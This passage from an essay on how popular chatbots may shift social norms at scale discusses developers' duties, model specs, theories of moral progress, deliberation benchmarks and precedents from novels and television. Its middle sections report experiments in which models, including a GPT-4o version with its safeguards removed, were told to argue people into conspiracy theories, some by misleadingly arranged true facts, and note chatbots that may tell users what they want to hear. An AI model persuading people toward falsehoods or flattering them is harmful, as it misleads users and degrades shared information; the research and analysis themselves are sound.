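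A larger problem for norms is that Lange's duties protect individual users. The cousin who receives a candid refusal may never have used a chatbot, so the developer has taken on no duty toward her. The user may be happy with the draft. A change in manners could therefore be bad for a society without harming any user in the way Lange describes.

But a duty to look can have a simpler basis. A factory has to check what it releases into a river because other people live downstream, whether or not they buy its products or trust its owners. Likewise, a developer whose single decision reaches a billion people has a reason to check its effects on everyone those people talk to. Unlike Lange's basis, this one requires some prospect of harm, so it is weaker where nobody can say whether the change in a norm would be good or bad. But a developer can't know which kind of change it is causing unless it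 looks.

### Looking without spying

Safety tests mostly examine single answers. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that this misses harms that develop through repeated use. They call this mistake "trajectory neglect" and warn against inferring that a system is safe for long-term use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be fine, but together the replies could make it harder for that person to consider other explanations.

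Li and colleagues say such harms get less attention than disasters because they have no dramatic moment and are hard to attribute and measure. Someone who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, or may be using it because they are lonely. In a four-week trial that Li and colleagues discuss, the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned at random had no significant effects on well-being, while people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Since the researchers didn't randomize the amount of use, the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause.

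Li and colleagues argue for assessing these risks mostly by analogy with social media, which they treat as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that harm is occurring. They would also match the effort to the product, requiring more evidence for a lasting personal adviser than for a tool that does one small task. Users should be able to report a harmful pattern without having to point to one offending sentence.

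Following one person over time would still miss some norm shifts. If a million people each send one candid refusal, each person's history may contain nothing worrying. A developer would have to compare outputs across users as well as over time, and reading everybody's conversations to do this might do more harm than the norm shifts themselves. Li and colleagues warn that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and Lange acknowledges that a duty to know about users is also a form of power over them.

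But much of the work doesn't require private conversations. The Grok audit used old public posts. A developer could test its own model on invented invitations before release and study how the drafts affect volunteers. It would need private data mainly to learn what users ask for and what they do with the answers.

This also qualifies the claim that only developers can see the overall pattern. Outsiders found the bias in Grok's explanations, but they could trace it to a single guideline only because X had published the instructions. A developer can see its own secret instructions, knows what its users ask for, and can test a model before anyone else has access to it. Those advantages are a good reason to expect more of developers than of outside auditors.

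### Developers' own commitments

OpenAI addresses influence at scale in the "red-line principles" of its Model Spec. The October 2025 version states that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped, and that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerns influence at scale. They cover matters such as teenage users, false premises and being clear about what a model can do.

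These red lines cover people who use a model to manipulate others, not a model whose ordinary answers lean one way. Other commitments come closer to covering the latter. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks the company's models to avoid steering users with an agenda. In its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The word "intentionally" leaves out cases like X's guideline, whose author asked Grok for "truthful" insights and could have sincerely denied any intention to compromise objectivity.

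OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if they obeyed or refused instructions according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." But it acknowledges that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgments. Its defaults therefore settle some moral questions for a very large number of people, even if users can override many of those defaults.

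The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's document connects influence with scale more directly. In it, the company asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because nudging so many people could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also points out that all copies of a model make similar choices, so consistent mistakes add up. Askell and Carlsmith make the related point that human oversight ranks so high among Claude's priorities because people need to be able to correct a model's mistaken values before they spread.

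A model that follows this advice will push its opinions less in each conversation. But its answers could still lean one way across all of them, and the model may not be able to detect a habit that appears only in the total. Only measurement across many conversations can show whether there is a lean. OpenAI has published tests that check its models against the Model Spec with a few examples for each point. Such tests can find departures from what the company intended, but they would miss a lean that follows from those intentions or that the Spec doesn't address.

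Companies also give their models more specific instructions than these public documents contain. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticizes the constitution for containing very little about Anthropic's additional guidelines, including where they come from and how they rank against each other. He also thinks it avoids the question of what should happen if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to a trustworthy information environment. Unpublished guidelines make it harder for outsiders to trace a lean in a model's answers to the decision that caused it, so the company that wrote them has more responsibility to look for one.

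## Telling harmful norm change from moral progress and neutral drift

Suppose a developer finds that its model has made a whole society more candid about declining invitations. The company can't determine from its measurements whether that is good or bad. Norms have always changed, mostly without anyone planning it, and some of the changes people now value most, such as the rejection of slavery, had determined opponents at the time. Anyone who calls a change harm or progress seems to assume that the old or new values, respectively, are right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how we could recognize progress "without begging the question in favor of our preferred answer".

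### No neutral baseline

A developer cannot avoid the problem by trying to build a model that influences nobody. An assistant that drafts a refusal, for example, has to give the real reason, an excuse or no reason at all, and each choice slightly reinforces one way of declining.

The usual ways of making a model neutral all favor something. A model that matched average opinion would help whichever views are already common, and might contribute to lock-in. One that agreed with each user would flatter them, and flattery makes people less willing to apologize. If a model always presented both sides, someone would have to decide which positions count as sides, and few people want a balanced account of whether slavery was wrong. Without chatbots, people would take their phrases from films, magazines and each other, which have slants too.

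So anyone who objects to a model's influence on people has to argue that it was worse than some particular alternative, either because of the norm it produced or because of how it produced it.

### Judging the new norm

Tests of content evaluate the norm itself. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell concentrate on gains in "moral inclusivity" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), meaning that people extend moral concern to beings they used to leave out. They regard this as an especially important type of progress, but not the only one. Abolition and women's suffrage are both examples of such gains.

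We can apply this test without knowing where a norm came from, but it doesn't settle much about the changes a chatbot is likely to cause. For example, whether a guest gives the real reason for missing a wedding has no bearing on who counts morally. People also disagree about inclusion in hard cases such as abortion, where each side thinks the other leaves someone out.

According to the Freedom Center's summary of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell hold that humans evolved a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and that conditions determine which prevails. This suggests that a model whose answers exaggerate the threat from outsiders might make users less inclusive, even if it never produces an argument that outsiders matter less.

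### Judging how it came about

Tests of process judge how people arrived at a norm. Philip Kitcher's version uses an ideal conversation. As Kellogg (2022) explains in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, the conversation must include the perspectives of everyone with a stake in the matter, and its participants must engage with one another and consider only proposals consistent with the best available information. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through an indefinitely long series of such conversations. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* adds that Kitcher means real people to use the method and expects them to open their hearts as well as exchange arguments.

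One of Kitcher's commentators objects that much moral progress came about when oppressed people eventually took some power. Nobody invited the suffragists to discuss their right to vote. When officials in St. Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, and its nine justices, all men, ruled against her. Kellogg thinks that neither conversation nor a seizure of power explains how people come to give up firm preferences. In his view, long conflicts can change people's habits and even what they are arguing about. For example, the American debate on assisted dying was once about whether such a death was suicide or homicide. After a court convicted the doctor Jack Kevorkian in 1999, the debate shifted to the conditions under which the law should allow it.

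Anderson treats conflict as a way of learning. Anderson (2015) argues that philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to change proslavery opinion because social power had biased the people who needed to hear them, so the enslaved and their allies needed stronger methods. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) groups argument, litigation, protest and revolution as "contention", which can force the powerful to take seriously the claims of people they wrong. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, similarly treats social movements as a source of moral inquiry as well as political change.

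Anderson's other method is the experiment in living, in which a society tries out a norm and learns from the results. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried forms of free labor after slavery. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people, by contesting the terms of their work, helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. Her account is worrying for animals and future generations, because they can't protest or take part in experiments.

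A private exchange with a chatbot is a poor place to contest a norm. A user can disagree with a draft, but her cousin isn't in the conversation, other users won't hear her objection, and the employees who wrote the guideline probably won't either.

Kitcher's and Anderson's accounts suggest five criteria for a model's influence on norms:

- *Open reasons.* People change their minds because of considerations that they could state and check.
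- *Awareness.* They know that a model is influencing them, and in which direction.
- *Ability to contest.* Those affected, including people who don't use the model, can object in a way that might change the developer's policy.
- *Reversibility.* People can return to the old norm if the new one turns out badly.
- *Surviving variety.* Enough people still do things differently for others to compare the results.

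A change can meet all five criteria and still be a mistake, or fail them and be harmless. For Anderson, if people reached a new norm through learning, that is a reason to believe it is an improvement. A norm they reached some other way lacks that support but may still be fine. Much harmless drift fails the first two criteria because it concerns choices nobody has a considered view on, such as whether to say "mug" or "cup". A reasonable definition of neutral drift is a change that nobody affected would have good grounds to complain about, even after finding out how it happened. To call a change harmful, a critic has to identify someone it wrongs or leaves worse off.

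### Deliberative polls as a standard

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to measure good influence without deciding which opinions are right. Their standard is the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. A second survey then shows how their opinions have changed.

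Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and some were about national policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the only hidden instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker, so the experiment measures the models' default influence on people who have chosen to discuss a subject.

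Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for both the national questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but these p-values don't measure how closely the changes matched. The researchers found no evidence of the association among people who had talked about travel.

The spread of opinions, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, while people with opposing views don't. The chatbots did slightly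 better than the polls, though, if the goal is to preserve a variety of opinions.

The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the others. People may therefore be unable to judge a model's influence by how much they like talking to it.

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, because people can agree that deliberation is a fair process without agreeing on a wealth tax. But the benchmark compares only the results of deliberation and of talking to a chatbot, so a chatbot that lied to users until they agreed with the polls would score very well. The researchers accept that chatbots may change minds in a different way than deliberation does, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They also point out that a model might give people better information than the polls' organizers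 did, in which case it would be wrong to penalize the model for a different result.

Deliberation isn't a neutral standard either. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Anderson's work on slavery raises a more serious doubt. A deliberative poll of American voters in 1840 might well have endorsed slavery, since the sample would have excluded the enslaved and a balanced briefing would have given the slaveholders' case equal space. The benchmark also covers only policies that people already argue about, so it misses manners that change without argument. It is most useful for flagging cases where a model moves opinion in the opposite direction from a poll, which someone should then investigate.

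### Three small shifts

The rise and fall of "delve" looks like neutral drift, since the word replaced nothing that anyone had reason to protect. Only the people who had always used it might have grounds to complain, and their complaint is about the reaction against the word rather than its spread.

The shift of Indian writing toward Western style is a stronger candidate for harm. Writers could see and reject GPT-4o's suggestions, but the model gave no reasons for them. Cultures have always borrowed from each other, and an employee with an American boss may want to sound American. Readers have a stronger complaint than writers, because they may lose sight of Diwali as a religious festival. People could easily reverse the change today because they remember how they used to write, but this would be harder for a generation that learned to write from AI-assisted text. A test of inclusion would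 not detect any of this, since nobody loses moral standing.

People would dispute the content of the brief shift toward personal focus. If the 23-year-old who pays half the rent at home gives more weight to personal interests, they might become selfish, or they might correct a habit of giving up too much. Anderson's attention to power is useful here because it matters who has been making the sacrifices. If daughters have always been the ones to stay and help, a push toward their own interests could be overdue.

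The evidence on the process is mixed. The chatbots recommended nothing, so users had no claim to check or dispute, but the shift had largely disappeared by the next dilemma. It would change a norm only if enough people made decisions under its influence to change what families expect of each other.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The conspiracy experiments are a better test of the process criteria because researchers have varied the process. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by responding to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

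The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and report that the results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

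Later studies extended the method to harder cases. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that it reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, especially among the firmest believers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that it worked within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Evidence that it affected other conspiracy beliefs a month or two later was mixed.

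Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out why the conversations work. The table shows results from the first of the two experiments in their paper, *Just the Facts*.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
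| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about something else.

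The influence of the conspiracy conversations does well on the criteria of awareness and open reasons. Telling people about the AI's goal made little difference, while removing its evidence and arguments reduced the effect by about two thirds. Warnings didn't weaken the influence of biased autocomplete either, so an influence that survives disclosure may be one that people can't resist. The conspiracy conversations differ in that their effect also depends on reasons that users can see.

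But people can see a reason without being able to check it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version had similar effects. Participants in both experiments also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it.

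The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by about 11 points, while arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. Some of that increase came from true facts that the model had selected or arranged misleadingly. A criterion of open reasons therefore has to require that the reasons be true and fairly chosen. Somebody has to judge whether they are, so a test of process depends partly on content.

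That judgment is relatively easy for most conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories in these experiments as false. But some conspiracies are real, and a model that talked everyone out of every suspicion could help hide one. A moral norm is harder to judge because there may be no fact to check it against.

What participants would say publicly also differed from what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful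 about posting things that might be false because it could damage their reputation. If so, an existing norm of accuracy keeps some false beliefs from spreading.

### A good norm that nobody noticed spreading

Suppose a model's drafts of party invitations always include a line asking whether any guest needs step-free access. Nobody at the company chose this, and most users leave the line in. After a few years people expect the question, and hosts who don't ask seem thoughtless. The new norm is progress in its content, because people who used to miss parties can now attend, but the process that produced it fails the criteria of open reasons and awareness.

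Someone who judges norms by their content could reply that the guest in the wheelchair has no reason to care how the line got there. People learn much of their decent behavior by imitation. If adopting a norm without examining it discredited the norm, most earlier norms would be discredited too, including the habit of not asking.

A defender of process would answer that this society got lucky. The same drafts could have spread a worse habit just as easily, and nobody would have noticed that either. People may also abandon a norm they have never had to defend once someone challenges it, perhaps by objecting that ramps are expensive. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes a dead dogma if people never discuss it. A developer that approves of its own accidental influence also has a conflict of interest.

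Both can be right, because one is judging the norm and the other is judging how a company affected people. A society could keep the question about access and still object to how it spread. Kitcher's test can also be applied after a norm has spread, since it depends on what people would endorse in an ideal conversation, not on whether they had one first. Disabled guests, hosts and venue owners could discuss the norm now, and would probably keep it. But the model has already influenced what most of them consider thoughtless, so it would help to include people from places where few use the model, if such places still exist.

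A process that looks open can also produce a bad outcome. Virginia Minor had a public hearing, and the Court explained its decision. A defender of process can say that the procedure was flawed because women had no place on the Court, but others may suspect that defenders of process will find a flaw whenever they dislike a result. The defense holds up only if the flaw was visible before the result, as it was in Minor's case. A developer can apply the same test by recording who had a say in a guideline, and who didn't, before it learns how the guideline affects people's manners.

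## Public culture as a shared resource and the limits of individual consent

Public culture is the language, meanings and moral expectations that members of a society share and cannot each have separately. A guest who prefers a polite excuse can still write "I'm afraid I have another engagement", but whether her host takes it as polite depends on what the host has come to expect, which depends on what most people around them now write. If a chatbot changes part of public culture, the change also affects people who never agreed to use one.

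### Goods that nobody has alone

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in a 1990 essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods", that some goods are not just sums of benefits to individuals. As Vuille (2013) reconstructs the argument in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, it starts from the fact that some events need a background of shared meaning. A wave of the hand, for example, is a greeting only among people who take it as one. Taylor thinks values can also depend on such a background. He values relations of frankness and equality, but they might have seemed incomprehensible or even wrong in medieval Japan.

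Taylor then contrasts a culture with a dam. A dam is good only for its effects, and people could get those effects in other ways. Someone rich enough might even use a force field to protect only his own land from floods. But frankness can't exist without a culture that recognizes it, and nobody could create that culture for himself alone. Taylor concludes that if frankness is good, the culture that makes it possible is good in itself and not just as a means.

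Vuille doubts that culture has value in itself just because valuable things depend on it. Coffee requires matter, but enjoying coffee doesn't mean valuing matter for its own sake. A despot can also shut people out of much of their culture, for instance by denying them an education. These objections weaken the claim that culture has value in itself, but a guest still needs other people's understanding to be frank or tactful. Vuille prefers a narrower class of social goods, such as friendships and parties, which are good for one person only if they are also good for others. A guest's polite excuse fits this class quite well, since it works only if the host is also happy not to hear the real reason.

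It's unclear whether any one person can claim a right to a good that nobody can have alone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron addressed this question in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), prompted by talk of human rights to peace and a healthy environment. According to Marmor's *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (2001), Waldron holds that the conviviality of a party has value only to the guests as a group, so no individual can have a right to it. Marmor replies that a convivial party is good for each guest, even though no guest could enjoy it alone. One person can therefore have a complaint of her own when a shared good gets worse.

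Marmor still denies that people have a right to common goods, but for a moral reason. A right to solidarity, for example, would give other people a duty to value solidarity, and a liberal society should let people choose their own values. People can, however, claim a fair share of a common good that already exists. Members of a democracy have a right to an equal share of political power, though not to political power as such. *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta, 2005) is less restrictive, arguing that individuals often have conditional rights to such goods.

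On Marmor's view, the guest can't demand that everyone else keep valuing tact. She might still claim a fair say in what counts as tactful, as people can claim a fair share of political power, though Marmor doesn't discuss this.

Ronald Dworkin's reason for protecting a culture doesn't depend on anyone having a right to it. In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), he distinguished particular books and paintings from the cultural structure, centered on language, that makes them possible. He thought that a rich structure "multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value", and that people should act as its trustees for future generations. A language in which people can decline an invitation either frankly or tactfully is richer, in this sense, than one that allows only frankness. So a society that loses the tactful way loses something, even if frankness is better. But some losses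 are welcome. Hardly anyone wants to bring back "thou", which English speakers once used for intimates and social inferiors.

### What people can use up

Economists would not normally say that people can use up a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses a stock of fish as its example of a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep people away from the fish and each catch leaves fewer for everyone else. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on such resources, and Charlotte Hess treated information as a common-pool resource in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003). In a later book, quoted in Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, they wrote that people had begun to notice congestion, free riding and "pollution" on the web. Deneulin and Townsend's *Public goods, global public goods and the common good* cites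 a typology that lists norms and cultural heritage among "human-made global commons".

Pollock accepts the comparison but thinks knowledge is fundamentally different from a traditional commons. In a chapter of Hess and Ostrom's book, Levine explains that they divide knowledge into artifacts such as articles, facilities such as libraries, and ideas. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who receives an idea from him learns from it without reducing what Jefferson knows. Similarly, however many guests plead another engagement, the next guest can still use the phrase. Languages even depend on being used, since they die when people stop speaking them.

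People can, however, deplete a culture's variety and its trustworthiness. When a writer adopts a chatbot's style, she makes public writing slightly more uniform for everyone. Trust is even more like a fishery, because each person who passes off a chatbot's letter as their own uses up a little of the trust that other senders depend on. A thoughtful letter of condolence is normally evidence that the sender took some trouble. If chatbots write one such letter in twenty, a reader can be 95 percent confident that a person wrote any given one, but if they write half, her confidence falls to 50 percent. A friend who spent an evening on his letter loses credibility along with everyone else.

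The comparison fails when someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Biologists can estimate how many fish a lake can lose each year, and everyone agrees that an empty lake is bad. Nobody can make a similar estimate for candor, and some people want more of it than others do. Ostrom found that people who share a fishery or pasture often manage it well under rules they make and monitor themselves. Fishers can monitor each other because they can see each other's boats, but chatbot users can't see how many other people are sending similar refusals.

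### Harm from many harmless acts

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg called a harm accumulative if many people's acts together cause it and no single person's act would be enough to cause it. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the example of car exhaust, which can reach an unhealthy level although no single car emits enough to hurt anyone.

Suppose the air in a valley stays healthy as long as cars emit no more than 1,000 kilograms of a pollutant a day. Each car emits one kilogram, and 1,500 people drive. If one of them stayed home, the total would still be 1,499 kilograms. Regulators could ban 500 cars, make every car a third cleaner, or give doctors and bus drivers priority. A driver can't work out her own limit from the principle that people shouldn't harm each other, because her limit depends on which scheme the regulators adopt. Feinberg therefore argued in *Harm to Others*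 (1984) that a public body has to set the threshold and decide how much each person may emit. A driver who then exceeds her allotment acts wrongly, even if her extra exhaust would be harmless by itself.

In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat propose a rule that wouldn't require a public body to monitor each polluter. The body would set a target for total emissions and make every factory liable for the entire excess. If ten factories together exceed the target by ten tons, each pays for all ten tons. Since nobody pays once the target is met, they all have a reason to cut their emissions until then. Applied to developers whose models lean in the same direction, such a rule would stop each company from blaming most of the effect on its rivals. But it would need a target, and no agency could set one for how candid a society should be.

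In the same article, Kernohan argues that rights can't justify protecting people from public accumulative harms, and that regulators should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests. One problem arises under H. L. A. Hart's theory, which treats a right as a kind of control over someone else's duty. If everyone in the valley could permit or forbid exhaust, a driver would need permission from all of them, and a single refusal would stop her from driving.

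Kernohan later extended the idea of accumulative harm to culture in *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998). Kernohan describes false assumptions about who is entitled to what as "cultural pollution" that harms people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is good. For example, colleagues may always ask the only woman in a meeting to take notes. Each request is trivial, but after years of them she could come to believe that her time matters less than theirs. Because such harm is diffuse, people often don't notice it. Kernohan concludes that a liberal state committed to equality must play a strong role in reforming culture.

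His argument depends on the claim that the assumptions are false and unequal. It could therefore apply to a model whose stories and letters slightly but regularly presented women as assistants. It doesn't apply so easily to a model that favors candor, because a candid society isn't obviously less equal than a tactful one. In either case, Marmor's point about autonomy would limit the state, which could fund alternatives or ban discrimination but shouldn't make people adopt its values.

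### Why users' agreement does not cover the total

People usually have no complaint about an effect they freely accepted. A boxer can't object to a fair punch. In *On Liberty*, Mill left people free to do things that affect others as long as those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A developer might say that its users choose to talk to its model and can stop whenever they like, so nobody else has grounds to object. That defense fails for the following reason:

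1. A user's agreement can cover the effects of her conversations on herself.
2. It can't cover effects on other people, unless they also agree or she has the standing to decide for them, as a parent does for a small child.
3. A norm consists partly of what people in a group expect of each other, so a changed norm also governs members who never used the model.
4. Therefore, even if every user agreed to everything the model does, their agreement would not cover its aggregate effect.

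The first step makes an assumption that favors developers. Mill's requirement that consent be "undeceived" is hard to meet when most people who write with a biased assistant don't notice the bias. A warning in the terms of service that outputs may be biased doesn't help much if it omits the direction of the bias. But a developer could publish its model's known biases, and the other three steps would still hold even if users knowingly accepted them.

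The conclusion means only that a developer can't justify a model's influence by pointing to its users' consent. It doesn't make the influence wrong, because the second step doesn't imply that people need consent for everything that affects someone else. A baker, for example, may open a shop across the street from another baker without asking him.

Marmor's discussion of voluntary groups suggests that people who dislike the new norm can't realistically ignore it, which answers one possible objection to the third step. A golf club can expect its members to share its values because they chose to join and can easily leave. Leaving a national culture is so hard that staying is hardly voluntary. Even academics, who worked hard to join their profession, may have nowhere else to do the work they care about. Similarly, the cousin who gets the candid refusal could avoid the new norm only if she stopped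 inviting her relatives to events.

If everyone in a country used the model and accepted its drafts, the only outsiders would be children and people not yet born, for whom Dworkin thought the living should act as trustees. But users would have agreed only to their own drafts, one at a time. Thejaswi and colleagues describe a case in which everyone has a good reason to adopt a model's writing style, although all would be better off if nobody did. Someone could reasonably want help with tonight's email and also vote against a future in which everybody writes alike. For their consent to cover the combined effect, people would have to agree to that effect itself, which is more like a political decision than a customer's choice. Who could make that decision for a society is a separate problem.

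### Novelists, preachers and advertisers

The argument about consent also applies to novelists. Readers buy a novel willingly, but it may change how people treat each other in towns where nobody has read it. Preachers and advertisers also influence people who never listened to them. In the late 1930s, De Beers, which then controlled most of the world's diamond supply, began a campaign that helped make a diamond ring an expected part of an American engagement. Many men who paid no attention to the advertisements have since been expected to buy one. If cultural influence required the consent of everyone it reached, nobody could publish a novel.

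Novels are a good objection to the view that influence without consent is always wrong. But if readers' consent can't cover a novel's wider effects, something else must make those effects acceptable. Anyone can read the whole book and see what it promotes. Critics can attack it, and other writers can answer it, as defenders of slavery answered *Uncle Tom's Cabin* with novels of their own. A model's influence is acceptable on the same grounds only as far as people can examine and answer it too. De Beers's campaign for diamond engagement rings is a less reassuring precedent, because no rival had as much reason to spend money telling couples that they didn't need a ring. People who think the campaign was harmless may think the same of a chatbot's slant, but others might conclude that both deserved more resistance.

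A developer could also say that nobody has a right to unchanged norms. *Cultural Success* similarly says that cultural rights entitle people to assistance, accommodation and recognition, but not to a successful culture. These entitlements give people a fair opportunity, but whether their culture succeeds depends partly on what others choose "under fair background conditions". Marmor likewise sees no reason why academics as a group should have a right to preserve the values they happen to hold now.

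The fact that people used to do things differently isn't a valid complaint against a new norm, but people can still complain that it spread under unfair conditions. If tact declines because people have tried candor and prefer it, its defenders have no grounds for complaint. They have a better case if it declines because one company's chatbot wrote candid drafts by default and few users noticed. Even then, fairness is hard to judge, because tact had its own advantages before chatbots, when parents drilled it into children who had no say.

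Requiring permission might also do more damage than the influence does. An official who could reject a model's values could suppress views he disliked, and a government has more power than any chatbot company. Kernohan's proposal that the state reform its culture raises the same worry. Users also have an interest in free expression, which includes getting help with opinions that officials dislike.

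Requiring permission would be less dangerous if the requirement applied only to the policies of developers with very large audiences, and not to users or individual answers. But a guideline that favors candor expresses a view about how people should treat each other, and a company has some claim to express such a view, as a magazine editor does. Weaker duties, such as publishing a model's known leanings or letting users choose a style, would leave people free to be as candid as they liked. The objection is therefore strong against rules about which values a model may promote, and much weaker against rules that make its leanings public.

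### A difference of kind or of degree

Popular models differ from novels partly because their influence is more concentrated. A handful of companies supply models that help write messages for hundreds of millions of people, whereas readers choose among countless authors. This difference is one of degree, but it can still matter a great deal. In the valley, the 1,400th car is no dirtier than the 900th, but by the time it arrives the air is already unhealthy. Similarly, an unusual slant adds to a culture's variety when one writer has it, but can reduce that variety when it appears in a large share of what people read.

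Concentration also makes Feinberg's problem easier, because a public body would have to deal with a few developers instead of millions of drivers. If one developer's policy were enough to change a norm for the worse, the harm wouldn't be accumulative across developers, since one company would have caused it.

The lack of real rivals is also a difference of degree. Competing companies' models often lean the same way, so switching between them gives users less of an alternative than switching between newspapers does. Companies could change this by deliberately offering different defaults.

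Invisibility looks more like a difference of kind, since nobody can read all of a model's output the way a critic reads a novel, although tests can reveal part of the pattern. It may matter more that the model's words reach other people under the user's name. The cousin knows that an advertisement comes from a company trying to sell her something, but she takes the candid refusal as evidence of what her relatives now consider good manners.

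In 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a book of sample letters for people who weren't sure how to write their own. Anyone who copied one sent Richardson's idea of good manners under their own name, and someone who has a chatbot write a refusal to a cousin does something similar. A recipient who owned Richardson's book could look the letter up, but a chatbot words each refusal differently, so the cousin has nothing to compare hers with.

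## Broadcasting rules and school curricula as precedents

Television networks and schools have long given millions of people the same stories and lessons, and courts have had to decide who may do this and on what terms. The influence of networks and schools is more open than a chatbot's, because everyone knows that schools teach values and anyone can watch the evening drama and see how its characters live. Studies in Brazil, Rwanda and China show that this kind of influence can be large enough to measure.

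### Smaller families on television

For decades most Brazilians, rich and poor, watched the 8 pm soap opera, or novela, and one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all the novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examines whether they led women to have fewer children. In 115 novelas from Globo's two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999, 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 percent had one. Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had never adopted a population control policy.

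Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in births after it arrived in an area with the change elsewhere. According to Conversable Economist's summary, *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5 percent of the average. That is about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling for women, and it accounts for about 7 percent of the total fall in fertility.

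Several details suggest that the novelas themselves mattered, not just owning a television. The 20 most popular baby names had a 33 percent chance of including the name of a main character from that year's novelas in areas that received Globo, compared with 8.5 percent elsewhere. The effect on births was stronger among women close in age to the heroines. In an earlier version of the study, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) found that births did not begin to fall before the signal arrived, and that a rival network showing mostly Mexican and American programs had no significant effect.

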